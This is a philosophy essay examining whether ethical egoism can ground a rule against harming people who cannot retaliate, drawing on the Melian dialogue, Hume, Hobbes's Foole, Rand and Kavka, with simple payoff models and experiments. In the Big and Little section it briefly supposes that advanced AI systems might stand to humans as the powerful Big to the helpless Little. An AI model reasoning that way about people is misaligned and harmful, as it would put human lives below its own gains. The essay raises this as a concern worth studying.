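Distance in time can protect an agent even from powerful victims who know who harmed them. Suppose a seventy-year-old factory owner buries drums of solvent that will reach the village wells in a hundred years. Even if his name is on every drum and the villagers of that time are rich and well armed, they can do nothing to him. Only his contemporaries could punish him, and they may not care about wells that will stay clean for the rest of their lives. On some theories of welfare, he could still lose something if he wants people to think well of him after his death, but without that wish he loses nothing.

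Someone can also belong to a group that supplies all the cooperation he needs. He may be no stronger or more secretive than the outsiders he harms, but he can do without their cooperation.

### The Athenians at Melos

In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers against Melos, an island colony of Sparta. The Melians had stayed neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta until the Athenians plundered their land. In *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides presents the talks before the siege as a dialogue. He was in exile at the time and must have composed much of it himself, so the dialogue is better evidence of how someone safe from retaliation could reason than of what the envoys said.

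The Athenians refuse at the outset to discuss right and wrong, which they think matter only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians therefore have to argue from Athenian interests, and they make much the same case as a modern defender of ethical egoism. They say that everyone benefits if people in danger can appeal to what is fair, and that Athens may need this protection itself, since its fall would bring the heaviest vengeance. The Athenians say they are content to take that risk. The Melians then warn that an attack will turn every neutral state into an enemy. The Athenians reply that the mainland states are free and will be slow to take precautions, and that they worry more about islanders and their own resentful subjects. When the Melians put their hopes in Sparta, the Athenians say that the Spartans avoid danger and won't cross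 to an island while Athens rules the sea.

These replies concern the likelihood and severity of retaliation, which an egoist has to estimate. But the Athenians also think that sparing Melos would harm them. Their subjects believe that states stay independent by being strong, and that when Athens leaves a state alone it does so out of fear, so friendship with a neutral Melos would look like weakness. Concern for reputation, which gives a small-town shopkeeper a reason not to rob people, gives Athens a reason to conquer an island that has done it little harm. In the terms of the table, the Athenians think their *P* is above 3.

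The Athenians would have preferred submission to a siege, and offered to let the Melians keep their land if they paid tribute. The Melians refused. They twice broke through part of the siege lines, but surrendered that winter after some treachery inside the city. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children as slaves, and sent 500 colonists to settle the island.

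### Hume's weaker creatures

Athens could in principle have met a stronger enemy, but Hume describes a case in which the powerful face no such risk. In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagines a species living among human beings, rational but so much weaker in body and mind that its members could never resist us or make us feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thinks "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no rights or property against us. They would hold their possessions only by our permission, and only our compassion would restrain us. He reasons that the rules of justice exist because they are useful, and that they have no use when the powerful can exercise their power without any inconvenience to themselves.

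The creatures in Hume's example have everything needed for harm to matter to them. *Hume on Resentment* points out that they can obey, give up their possessions and resent their inferior status. But they have no part in making the conventions of justice and do not benefit from them.

Hume, who was not an egoist, based justice on its usefulness to the public. He also thought that people naturally feel for one another, so the powerless creatures he imagines keep some protection even without justice. Ethical egoism cannot offer them even that protection. An egoist may treat them gently if cruelty upsets him, but he has no duty to hold back if it does not.

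Hume says that humans can plainly harm animals without fear of retaliation. He adds that Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards the "Indians", and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. In many countries, he says, men together are strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, but women commonly break up the men's alliance through social skill and charm. This is a weak safeguard because it leaves a woman's property and safety dependent on whether particular men like her.

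He also describes how justice spreads. A family adopts rules for its own members. When several families join together, the rules extend to the whole of the new society but do not apply beyond it. When societies begin to trade, the rules extend further. This is an optimistic account of moral progress, but it also implies that people with whom nobody needs to trade remain outside the rules.

### Group egoism

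The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the problem of group egoism. In his formulation, as given in *Justice, Reasons, and Moral Standing* (2009), reciprocity gives each person a reason to keep moral rules only towards people whose cooperation he needs, and nobody needs everyone's. Members of a powerful group may need one another's cooperation but nothing from a weak group, so the rules they have reason to keep will protect only members of their own group.

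Suppose a thousand people farm a valley and a dozen poor families live on the hill above it. A valley farmer can rob a hill family for a one-off gain of 2 points. If he values each round at 0.9 times the one before, losing 1 point in every later round is equivalent to losing 9 points now. He therefore gains from the robbery unless the family's hostility loses him more than about 0.22 points a round. If he gets only a few eggs from them each spring, he loses less than that, so he gains by robbing them. Robbing another valley farmer would ruin him, because the whole valley would stop dealing with him.

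The farmers don't have to be powerful as individuals. Any hill man might beat any farmer in a fight, and each farmer is as vulnerable to the other farmers as anyone in an ordinary town. He can be scrupulously honest with them and brutal to the hill families, and on the egoist's account neither is a mistake. Their disapproval of his cruelty would give him a reason to stop, but egoism gives them no reason to disapprove unless the cruelty harms their own interests.

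Philosophers disagree about what this result proves. *Justice, Reasons, and Moral Standing* defends a theory that bases justice on mutual advantage, and concedes that the theory revises ordinary morality. Many moral philosophers reject such theories for that reason. An ethical egoist can accept that there is no duty to spare the hill families and say that ordinary morality is wrong about them. But he can't then claim to have derived the ordinary rule against harm, because that rule protects them.

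### Big and Little

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the problem with two men, Big and Little, who can each either make one happy day for himself or give two happy days to the other. If both give, each gets two days, and if neither does, each gets one. So far this is a prisoner's dilemma. But Big can also burn Little alive and get three happy days from it. As an egoist, he chooses this over the two days he would get from cooperating.

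The less Little has to offer, the less Big needs to gain from burning him. If Little can give only 1.1 happy days, Big will burn him for 1.2. If Little can give nothing, Big will burn him for any gain beyond what Big could get by himself. Little's pain is just as great in each version, but it plays no part in Big's reasoning. Carlsmith raises the case partly because advanced AI systems might one day be in Big's position, with people in Little's.

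An egoist may object that Big is being short-sighted, because he can gain nothing more from Little once Little is dead. If the two meet repeatedly, cooperation is worth 2/(1 − *w*) to Big. Burning Little is worth 3 now and 1 in each later round, when Big is alone, for a total of 3 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is worth at least as much if *w* is 1/2 or more, so a patient Big will spare a useful Little. But if Little falls ill and can no longer give anything, Big has no reason to keep him alive.

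Big may also have a better option than burning Little or cooperating with him. The comparison assumes that Little gives only if Big gives in return. If Big can frighten him into giving for nothing, Big gets his own day and Little's two, which equals what he gets from the fire. When Little can give only 1.1 days, enslaving him yields 2.1 and burning him yields 1.2. Big then has a self-interested reason to keep Little alive as a slave, much as the Athenians preferred a Melos that paid tribute to one they had destroyed. A rule against harm forbids both burning and enslaving Little, since it rules out coercion.

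### Experiments with unequal players

Experiments have tested how people behave when one player is stronger or richer than the other. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, had 120 people in London play a prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds, without telling them exactly how long it would last. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 unit and mutual defection gave 0. A player who defected against a cooperator got 3, and the cooperator lost 2. After each round, either player could pay 1 unit to fine the other. The fine took 1 unit from the other player if the punisher was weak and 4 if the punisher was strong. Everyone played one game against a partner of the same type and one against a partner of the other type.

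| | Cooperation with a weak partner | Cooperation with a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong players** | 78% | 84% |
| **Weak players** | 70% | 77% |

Both types cooperated more with strong partners, as one would expect from the reciprocity argument. But the differences were modest, and strong players still cooperated with weak partners in more than three-quarters of the rounds. Players who had defected were far more likely to switch to cooperation if their partner had just cooperated (48%) than if the partner had also defected (10%), and adding a fine produced no further improvement.

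Strong players could hurt their partners more, but they were still open to retaliation. A weak partner could defect, impose a fine or sit out a round, and a strong player whose partner stopped cooperating could get at most 0 per round instead of 1. By the same formula as before, restraint was in the interest of anyone who gave the next round a weight of at least 2/3. Bone and colleagues let players sit out because they wanted to study punishment and rule out coercion, in which the victim would be better off escaping but cannot. The experiment therefore does not cover the situations of the Melians and Little.

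A follow-up, *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, let players choose how much to cooperate. Strong players again punished more, especially when their partner was weak, while weak players were less likely to punish a strong partner. This counts against the reciprocity argument, which needs the weak to be willing to punish the strong. In the first experiment, however, weak players punished defectors slightly more often when the defector was strong, so the evidence is mixed.

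Bone and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which senior players could exploit junior ones by suggesting that they invest more and punishing them if they didn't. The juniors refused to obey when they knew that the seniors were exploiting them, but were more compliant when they did not know how much the seniors earned. People sometimes resist even when giving in would benefit them more, so exploiting them is riskier than exploiting a purely self-interested B. This also gives an exploiter a reason to conceal his profits.

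*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) reports experiments on inequality in resources. In the simplest version, 550 students in Beijing played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. Each pair received 48 units of income a round, divided either 24 and 24 or 36 and 12. Players then decided how much of their income to put into a common fund, which grew by a factor that depended on who had contributed and was then split equally.

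Wang and colleagues calculated that two patient players could sustain full contributions by reciprocity in every version except the one in which the richer player's contributions were also less productive than his partner's. That player can keep his 36 units whatever his partner does, and he would end up with less than 36 if both gave everything. Like A when hostility yields more than 3, he does better with no cooperation than with full cooperation, and no threat from his partner can change that.

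The students' behaviour partly fitted this analysis. Pairs contributed about 70% of their income when the players were equal, and about 55% when the richer player was less productive. Both players gave everything in only 18.3% of rounds when the richer player was less productive, against 43.5% when the richer player was more productive. But in groups of four, these two kinds of inequality produced similar contributions. *Fairness views and cooperation under varying levels of economic inequality* surveys other evidence on unequal incomes and finds it mixed too, though several experiments found that inequality lowered contributions.

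Keeping one's money out of a common fund is much milder than robbing or killing someone, and no ethics committee would let researchers give people a real chance to rob or kill with impunity. The sums were also small. The average player in London went home with £16.69. The experiments show that people often cooperate with weaker or poorer partners. They can't show that cooperating is in the stronger player's interest outside the laboratory, because the experimenters choose the payoffs.

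### How secure anyone really is

An egoist can reply that almost nobody can count on impunity. According to the Hobbes scholar Hoekstra, Hobbes thought the stronger remain highly vulnerable to the weaker, so natural inequalities never produce a stable hierarchy. Hume wrote that Europeans were "tempted to imagine" themselves beyond the reach of justice, which suggests how easily the powerful overrate their position. Athens lost the war twelve years after it conquered Melos. Some of Sparta's allies then wanted to destroy the city and enslave its people, much as the Melians had warned.

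This is a good reply to someone whose advantage is slight. Suppose A believes that hostility would give him 3 a round, and *w* is 0.9. Harming B is then worth 32 to him, and refraining is worth 30. If he is wrong about his strength and hostility gives him only 1 a round, harming is worth 14. He should refrain if the chance that he is wrong is more than 1 in 9, and few people can be sure enough of their own safety to put the chance lower than that.

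But the reply weakens quickly as the advantage grows. If A expects 4 a round from hostility, harming B is worth 41, and A should harm him unless the chance that A is wrong is above about 41%. The Athenians were probably overconfident, but they had considered the possibility of defeat and thought the empire worth the risk. It is also unclear whether sparing Melos would have made them safer. Sparta's allies had many other grievances, and Sparta ultimately refused to destroy Athens.

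The reply also works much better against some kinds of protection from retaliation than others. Someone who relies on force may meet a stronger enemy, and the hill families may find allies in the next valley. The factory owner runs no comparable risk from the people who will drink from the poisoned wells, because he will be dead before they are born.

Fear of a reversal can even be a reason to do more harm. A ruler who worries that his victims may one day recover can protect himself by treating them well or by making sure that they never recover. Which is safer depends on the case, and an egoist has to choose the safer one. The Athenian envoys at Melos said that they feared rebellious subjects more than they feared Sparta. When Melos surrendered, the Athenian army killed all the grown men it captured, which left none of them to rebel.

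## Whether harming others damages the one who does it

A defender of the derivation can argue that wrongdoing is itself bad for the wrongdoer, without relying on retaliation. On this view, the Athenians who killed the men of Melos damaged themselves by doing it, whatever anyone did to them afterwards. Neither strength nor secrecy would protect wrongdoers from this damage, and everyone would have a self-interested reason to spare even people who could never retaliate.

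The hardest case for this view is the prudent predator, who harms others rarely, carefully and without regret. Suppose a solicitor manages the money of old people who have no relatives. Three times in a forty-year career he robs a client too confused to notice, and each victim spends her last years in a worse nursing home than she could have afforded. Nobody finds out. The solicitor is honest in all his other dealings, has a happy family and good friends, and never thinks about the three clients. An egoist who condemns the robberies has to say what the solicitor lost by committing them.

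### Plato's comparison with illness

Plato answers Glaucon at the end of Book IV of the *Republic*. In the Internet Classics Archive translation, Socrates divides the soul into reason, appetite and spirit, which is the source of anger and pride. He separates spirit from appetite with a story about Leontius, who passes some corpses at a place of execution, wants to look, struggles with himself, and then runs up to them cursing his eyes. Leontius is angry at his own desire, so the anger and the desire must belong to different parts of his soul. Spirit also differs from reason, because small children are full of spirit long before they can reason.

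In a just person each part of the soul does its own work. Reason rules because it looks after the whole soul, spirit supports it, and appetite obeys. Injustice is a revolt by one part against this order. Socrates compares justice to health, in which the parts of the body govern and obey one another as nature intends, and injustice to disease, in which that order breaks down. Just and unjust actions produce these conditions in the soul, just as wholesome and unwholesome things produce health and disease in the body. Nobody thinks life worth living with a ruined body, however much food, wealth and power he has, and Glaucon agrees that a ruined soul must be worse. Justice therefore benefits the just person "whether seen or unseen of gods and men".

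If this is right, the ring of Gyges makes no difference. But Plato needs a link between a person's inner order and how he treats others. Socrates says that a man in whom each part does its own work will not embezzle a deposit of gold, rob a temple or betray his friends, and Glaucon simply agrees. David Sachs pressed this objection in a well-known 1963 article. The solicitor seems well ordered by most of Socrates' tests. His appetites don't control him, he passes up hundreds of risky chances to steal, and he stays calm when he does steal.

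Plato could reply that the solicitor's reason does not really rule him, because it serves his greed. But the unjust man Plato describes most fully, in Book IX, is a tyrant ruled by one overwhelming passion, who has no friends and lives in fear. Because this tyrant is reckless, his misery is little evidence that a careful predator would also be miserable.

If injustice harms the soul as illness harms the body, the harm can also be slight. Miners and boxers knowingly damage their health for money, and some of them are right to think it worthwhile. If three robberies in forty years leave the solicitor's soul slightly out of order, an egoist has to weigh that damage against the gains. Plato's conclusion follows only if every injustice does more damage than any gain could make up for, and he argues for this by imagining a body that is already ruined.

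Other critics think Plato assumes what he has to prove. Michael Moehler objects in *Contractarianism* that Socrates changes the subject by taking for granted that morality is nobler than the pact for mutual protection Glaucon described. Plato's translator Paul Shorey concedes in a note, reproduced by Perseids, that Socrates "in a sense begs the original question" when he assumes earlier in Book IV that justice is a good.

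Even a person with a well-ordered soul might harm some people. In Book V of the *Republic*, Socrates forbids the citizens of his ideal city to enslave fellow Greeks or burn their houses, but lets them treat foreigners as the Greeks of his day treated one another. The Athenians, for example, had killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children.

### Hume's sensible knave

Hume discusses a more careful wrongdoer, the "sensible knave", in the conclusion of the *Enquiry* in which he imagined the powerless creatures. The knave accepts that society needs rules of property and that honesty is usually the best policy, so he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hobbes had already raised a similar challenge through a character he called the Foole.

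Part of Hume's answer is that knaves often overreach. They plan to cheat in moderation, meet a larger temptation, and lose their reputations for good. Like other warnings about misjudged risks, this doesn't apply to a knave who judges them well. But Hume thinks that even the successful knave is a dupe, because he has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Hume considers peace of mind and a satisfactory review of one's own conduct essential to happiness, and he adds that many of the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and the beauty of nature, cost nothing.

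Guilt hurts the wrongdoer, and it can deter people who have no reason to fear anyone else. Even mild guilt can outweigh a one-off gain if it lasts, as the hostility of a hill family can, and many people would feel at least that much. As Moehler explains, Hume thought people come to feel this guilt because, after living under the conventions of justice for long enough, they value them for their own sake.

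The solicitor, however, feels no guilt, and he enjoys conversation, study and the countryside as much as an honest man does. Hume admitted this difficulty. He wrote that if a man's heart does not rebel against the knave's reasoning, it would be hard to find an answer that would convince him. Hume gives people with an ordinary conscience a good reason not to envy the knave, but he doesn't claim to have shown the knave that he is making a mistake.

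Conscience also protects some victims much better than others. People tend to feel worse about wronging a neighbour than about wronging a foreigner, and many slaveholders seem to have felt little guilt. The valley farmers could rob the families on the hill without guilt, even if they would feel terrible about cheating one another.

Guilt is an awkward basis for an egoist's rule against harm. A person normally feels guilty because he thinks he has wronged somebody, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that guilt may presuppose a desire to do right that is not a desire for one's own good. If robbery were wrong only because the robber would feel bad afterwards, it is hard to see what he would feel bad about. And if a safe pill would permanently remove his guilt, an egoist with a secret and very profitable chance to rob someone ought to take the pill and commit the robbery, unless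 losing his conscience would harm him in other ways.

### Rand on producers and looters

Ayn Rand tried to show that the predator is wrong about his own interests, whatever he feels about them. In *The Objectivist Ethics*, Rand (1961) begins by claiming that only living things can have values, because only they must act in order to go on existing. In her view, nothing could be good or bad for an indestructible robot, but for a living thing, whatever furthers its life is good and whatever threatens it is bad. Animals know automatically what to pursue, but human beings survive by reason, which each person must choose to use. The standard for human beings is therefore "man's survival qua man", meaning survival as a rational being, through thought and productive work, over a whole lifetime.

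Ayn Rand argues that robbers and swindlers depend on the people who produce what they take, and that they succeed only "for the range of a moment" before they destroy their victims and themselves. She offers "any criminal or any dictatorship" as evidence. In a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reproduces, she says that the robber's evil lies in what he takes his interest to be, not in the fact that he pursues it.

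Rand also argues that the interests of rational people never conflict in a free society. *The "Conflicts" of Men's Interests* gives the example of two men who apply for one job. She says the loser has not sacrificed his interests, because wanting the job didn't make it his. She adds that he gains from living in a place where firms can choose between applicants, since a firm that never had more than one would have to close. In her view, a rational person trades value for value and never wants what he hasn't earned.

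Her critics reply that living off other people can be a good way to survive. Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, compares looters with a tribe that lives by hunting buffalo. The tribe depends on the buffalo, but that gives it no reason to stop hunting while they are plentiful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) notes that a society made up only of predators would collapse, but that a few predators among many producers may do well. Its examples of dictators who survived by terror include Stalin and Mao, who both lived past seventy and died in power. The economist David Friedman concludes, much as Rachels did, that self-interest usually but not always favours respecting other people's rights. Even Neera Badhwar, a philosopher sympathetic to Rand, concedes in Cato Unbound's *Yes We Can Get Along* (2010) that prudent free-riding is one way of reasoning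 well as a means to survival.

Nozick had questioned an earlier step in his 1971 article "On the Randian Argument", which, according to the blog Check Your Premises, started a series of articles, including some by Tibor Machan, Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen. Among other things, Nozick asked why a person who chooses to live must take his own long-term survival as his ultimate end, rather than, say, the greatest happiness of the greatest number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rand could answer that any other ultimate end, followed consistently, would lead to his death. But the solicitor does take his own life as his ultimate end, and the robberies don't shorten it.

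Rand can say that the solicitor survives but not "qua man", because robbery is not proper to a rational being. Huemer asks what "proper" means. If it means helping a person stay alive, the solicitor's robberies are proper. If it means helping him live "qua man", the definition is circular. If it means good in some other way, Rand has given up her claim that life is the only standard of value. The first part of her argument doesn't help, because it concerns the choice between existing and not existing, and the solicitor exists. Huemer returned to the problem in a separate article, *Egoism and Prudent Predation* (2004).

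Rand's defenders think critics have overlooked her account of interests. In *Egoism Explained*, a review of Tara Smith's 2006 book *Ayn Rand's Normative Ethics*, Hsieh complains that textbooks, including Rachels's, distort Rand's views. For Rand, a person's interests are objective, so a criminal who gets what he wants and escapes detection may not have gained anything. Rand thought deceit damages the deceiver's mind. He depends on the people he fools, fears exposure, and has to keep suppressing truths that could resurface, and all of this gradually lowers his self-esteem.

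This is probably true of many swindlers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that human psychology is too varied to support more than a rough generalisation. A small injustice can bring a large reward, and a forgetful or self-accepting person may feel no inner conflict over it. Doing right can also hurt a person psychologically, and Rand's own novels include honest men embittered by failure.

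Smith's 2024 book, *Egoism Without Permission*, makes the solicitor's case harder to answer. In passages quoted in the Mises Institute's critical review, *Selfishness of Soul?*, she argues that something is in a person's interest only if he desires it. Desire is not sufficient, because people can be wrong about what benefits them, but without it a supposed interest "is of no value to him". If the solicitor has no desire for integrity, Smith's account implies that losing it is not in itself a loss to him. She can reply that he wants a happy life and that integrity is a means to one. But then she needs evidence that he would have been happier without the stolen money, which his case does not provide.

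Rand's argument has another gap, because it applies only to people who choose to live, and a suicide bomber has chosen to die. Darryl Wright replies that choosing death without good reason reveals a corrupt character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this contradicts the premise that choosing death is not immoral, and that the main objection to the bomber is what he does to other people.

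### Two ways to understand the damage

Whether the solicitor has damaged himself depends on what self-interest includes. If self-interest is what a person wants or enjoys, the claim that wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer is a generalisation about human psychology. It may well hold for most people, but the exceptions include many of the people whom a rule against harm is most needed to restrain.

If virtue is part of a person's interest by definition, harming others always damages the one who does it. The solicitor lost some virtue with each robbery, whether he minded or not. But to know that robbery costs him virtue, we must already know that robbery is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a man who spitefully steps on somebody's gouty toes. An egoist has to say that this is wrong because injustice is bad for the man who does it. But it is unjust only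 because it hurts the person with gout. If stepping on the toes cured the gout, and the man did it for that reason, he would have done nothing unjust. The egoist therefore can't derive the rule against hurting people from the damage that breaking it does to him, because that damage depends on the rule. The man also owes his apology to the person he hurt rather than to himself.

Other theories of self-interest have the same problem. The solicitor has plenty of knowledge and friendship. If the list of objective goods includes these but not virtue, whether the robberies leave him with less of them is again a question of fact. On a hybrid theory, he loses nothing by giving up virtue, since he neither wants nor enjoys it.

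A defender might argue that virtue belongs on the list. Most parents would not want their son to live like the solicitor, even if they knew he would be happy and never be punished, and they might say they felt this for his sake. That is some evidence that virtue is part of a good life. But parents also care about the old people in the nursing homes, so it is hard to tell how much of their reluctance is concern for their son's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a broader objection. If all of a man's preferences favour ignoring other people's troubles, and he has no false beliefs about the consequences, it seems implausible and paternalistic to tell him that helping them is in his interest. He may have a duty to help, and the world might be better if he did, but it doesn't follow that he would be better off.

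For harming others always to be against a person's interest, virtue would also have to outweigh everything else that is good for them. A man who will die unless he pushes a stranger out of a lifeboat loses some virtue by pushing him, but if he refrains, he loses his life, including perhaps forty more years in which to be virtuous. The Stoics could tell him to refrain, because they held that virtue is the only good. An egoist who counts virtue as one good among several may have to tell him to push.

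### Brink's more hopeful view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Brink's work of 1997 and 2003 for a more optimistic verdict. Brink develops an idea with roots in Plato, Aristotle and the British Idealists, a school of nineteenth-century philosophers that included T. H. Green. He builds on Aristotle's description of a friend as "another self". A woman of sixty is the same person she was at twenty largely because her beliefs, memories and plans have developed out of one another. Similar but weaker connections hold between people who live, talk and plan together, since each shapes what the others think and want. If such connections give her a reason to care about her own future, they also give her a reason to care about her friends, whose good becomes part of hers.

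This is a more promising argument than adding virtue to the list, because it starts from a theory of what makes someone the same person over time and doesn't presuppose that harming people is wrong. It also applies to harm done in secret. Someone who ruins a close friend has damaged part of his own good, even if he feels no guilt and the friend never learns who did it.

But the connections weaken with distance, and Brink accepts that a person's reasons for concern weaken with them. The solicitor is closely connected with his wife and friends, and hardly at all with three confused clients. Brink can say that people live fuller lives when they share them with more people, which gives the solicitor a reason to get to know his clients better, but not much reason to spare a client he doesn't know. If her losses count for a twentieth as much to him as his own, he still gains by robbing her unless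 she loses at least twenty times what he takes.

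## Hobbes on equal vulnerability, agreements and the state

Brink's argument gives the solicitor little reason not to harm people he hardly knows. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), tried to give everyone a reason not to harm others without assuming that anyone cares about anyone else. He argues that every ordinary person is vulnerable to others. He also thinks that fear of one's neighbours is too weak to keep the peace, so he adds a state that punishes people who break it.

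### From equality to war

Hobbes grants that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but he thinks the differences are too small for anyone to rely on. The weakest man can kill the strongest "either by secret machination or by confederacy" with others in the same danger. People are even closer to equal in good sense, which comes from experience. Hobbes jokes that nearly everyone is content with his own share of wisdom, which is usually a sign that something has been shared out fairly.

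Hobbes argues that because people are roughly equal, they have equal hopes of getting what they want, and two people who want something only one can have become enemies. A man with a good farm can expect others to join forces and take his crops, freedom or life, and the new owners then face the same danger. Hobbes names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust makes them attack for safety, and love of glory makes them attack over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

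Distrust can make people attack even when they would rather live in peace. Suppose A has no taste for conquest. He gets 3 if he and his neighbour B both hold back, 2 if only he attacks, 1 if both attack and 0 if only B attacks. If the chance that B will attack is *q*, holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*) to A and attacking is worth 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, so A should hold back only if *q* is below 1/2. If being attacked while holding back means death, worth −5 instead of 0, he should attack whenever *q* is above 1/7. B can reason in the same way about A, and they may end up in a fight that neither wanted. Hobbes thinks such anticipation is reasonable. He says even modest people must extend their power, because some others enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires.

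Hobbes defines war as any period in which people know that others are ready to fight, whether or not they are fighting. Nobody farms, builds or trades in such a period, because nobody can count on keeping the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He reminds doubters that even with laws and armed officers, they lock their doors against their fellow citizens and their chests against their own children and servants. A locked door shows only that the owner expects a few thieves, but where being caught off guard means death, a fairly small chance of attack is enough to make peaceful people strike first.

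### The laws of nature and the sword

In this condition everyone may do whatever he thinks will keep him alive, including to other people's bodies, and nothing is unjust. But people can use reason to find a way out. Hobbes defines a law of nature as a general rule that forbids a person to do what would destroy his life or deprive him of the means of preserving it. In chapter 14 of the Standard Ebooks edition, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, he says that people must seek peace if they have any hope of it, and otherwise defend themselves however they can. To get peace, a person should give up his right to everything if others will do the same, and keep only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself.

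Chapter 15, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, adds that people must keep their agreements. It also forbids pointless cruelty, displays of contempt, and claiming rights that one would refuse to others. For readers too busy to follow the reasoning, Hobbes sums up all the laws in one rule: "Do not that to another, which thou wouldst not have done to thyself".

This negative golden rule is close to the ordinary rule against harm, and Hobbes's system includes the exception for self-defence. He says nobody can give up the right to resist a violent attack, because nobody could gain by doing so. He also says the laws of nature always require people to want the laws to be in force, but require people to act on them only when others will too. Someone who obeyed them when others did not would "make himself a prey to others".

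Agreements do not provide this security by themselves. Hobbes calls an agreement a covenant if at least one party must be trusted to do his part later. *The Resurgence of the Foole* treats this as a prisoner's dilemma in which one party moves first. Once A has kept his side, B does better by breaking hers. A foresees this, so he breaks his own side first, leaving them both where they were before the agreement. Hobbes therefore holds that when nobody has power over both parties, any reasonable suspicion that arises after they agree makes the covenant void. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", he writes in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*.

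His solution is for everyone to agree to give up the right of governing themselves to one man or assembly, on condition that the others do the same. This sovereign makes covenants safe by punishing those who break them, and the punishment has to be greater than the benefit they expect from the breach. Suppose harming someone brings, with probability *d*, a punishment that takes away *F* points. Harming a peaceful neighbour is then worth 5 − *dF*, so restraint is the better choice if *dF* is more than 2. A punishment of 3 is enough if it is certain, but if the courts catch only one offender in ten, the punishment has to exceed 20.

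This improves on the argument from reciprocity because it applies even if the two parties will never meet again, and it can protect people who could never retaliate. If one sovereign rules both the valley and the hill, a farmer who robs a hill family has to fear the sovereign, however weak the family is.

### The Foole's objection

Hobbes presents the case against his own view through the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them counts as injustice. But since each person is responsible for his own survival and happiness, he thinks it reasonable for a person to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. The benefit is greatest when it puts the person beyond the power of others. The Foole's example is an heir who kills his father to inherit the crown. The ancestor of Gyges also gained a throne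 by killing a king, and he needed the ring much less once he was king.

In his reply, Hobbes sets aside promises between people who have no security that the other will perform, because such promises bind nobody. He asks whether it is reasonable to break a covenant when the other party has already performed, or when some power will make him perform. He argues that it is not, because in a state of war nobody can survive without allies. A man who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks this reasonable, can join or remain in a society only if its members make a mistake about him. He may be lucky, but he can't reasonably stake his life on other people's mistakes. Seizing a crown is unreasonable too, because the attempt will probably fail, and if it succeeds it teaches others to do the same to the new king.

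Hobbes's answer thus depends on what people can foresee rather than on how things turn out. *Philosophy 433*, a set of University of Michigan course notes, suggests that on his view a breach may happen to serve a person's interest but never maximises his expected interest. But if losing the protection of society would be a thousand times as bad as the breach is good, the breach is foolish unless the chance of discovery is below one in a thousand. That gives most people a good reason not to cheat, but not someone whose chance of discovery is one in a hundred thousand.

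The reply works best when the breach is public. A man who breaks a covenant secretly declares nothing, and his allies keep him because they have no evidence against him. Hobbes would say he is still relying on their mistakes. But it can be reasonable to rely on a mistake if one has good evidence that it will continue, as the solicitor did when he chose clients too confused to check their accounts. Vanderschraaf's *The Invisible Foole* (2009) builds a challenge to Hobbes around a character who, like the shepherd with the ring, can break faith with others undetected.

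Hobbes also speaks only of a man who deceives "those that help him". Where no sovereign rules both valley and hill, his argument gives a valley farmer no reason to deal honestly with a hill family whose help he doesn't need. If the farmer has no covenant with the family, Hobbes would not even call robbing them unjust, since he defines injustice as breaking a covenant.

### Kavka's rule egoism

Gregory Kavka, who named the problem of group egoism, thought Hobbes had a better answer to the Foole. Worsnip, in *Hobbes and normative egoism*, distinguishes two kinds of egoist. An act-egoist judges each act by all its effects on himself, including the distant ones. A rule-egoist follows whichever rules would serve him best over time, even on occasions when breaking them would serve him better. Gauthier also read Hobbes as a rule-egoist, and saw him as a forerunner of the constrained maximizer, someone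 who keeps fair agreements with others who are disposed to do the same, even when he would gain by cheating.

Kavka's version relies on extreme caution. Expulsion from society is a disaster that no ordinary gain can make up for, and someone who decides case by case whether to keep his covenants risks it every time he breaks one. If each breach carries a 1% chance of expulsion, a man who breaks fifty covenants has about a 40% chance of being expelled. He can avoid this danger by always keeping his covenants.

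The argument is much weaker against a rare and nearly certain gain. If the solicitor ran a one-in-a-thousand risk with each of his three robberies, his total risk of ruin was about 0.3%. People often accept small risks of disaster, as when they drive across town to see a friend. If that is reasonable, it is hard to see why an egoist should refuse a fortune that carries a smaller risk. Caution can even favour breaking a covenant. An heir who learns that the king plans to have him killed may be safer rebelling than staying loyal.

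Kavka could reply that many people are bad at judging when they can safely break a covenant. But "keep your covenants unless the gain is enormous and discovery is practically impossible" is also a rule, and people with good judgement would do better to follow it. Kavka accepted a similar limit to a related argument, that a moral life is in a person's interest because of its material and psychological rewards. He thought this argument held for the vast majority of people, but *Warmongers, Martyrs, and Madmen versus the Hobbesian Laws of Nature* (Cohen, 2002) quotes his admission that it may fail for "hardened but cautious immoralists or clever psychopaths".

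An egoist might instead follow the rules that would serve him best if everyone followed them, which would rule out the solicitor's robberies. But Worsnip points out that this view is not purely egoist. Since one person's obedience doesn't make everyone else obey, the reason for following such rules has to be something like fairness.

### Armies, states and castes

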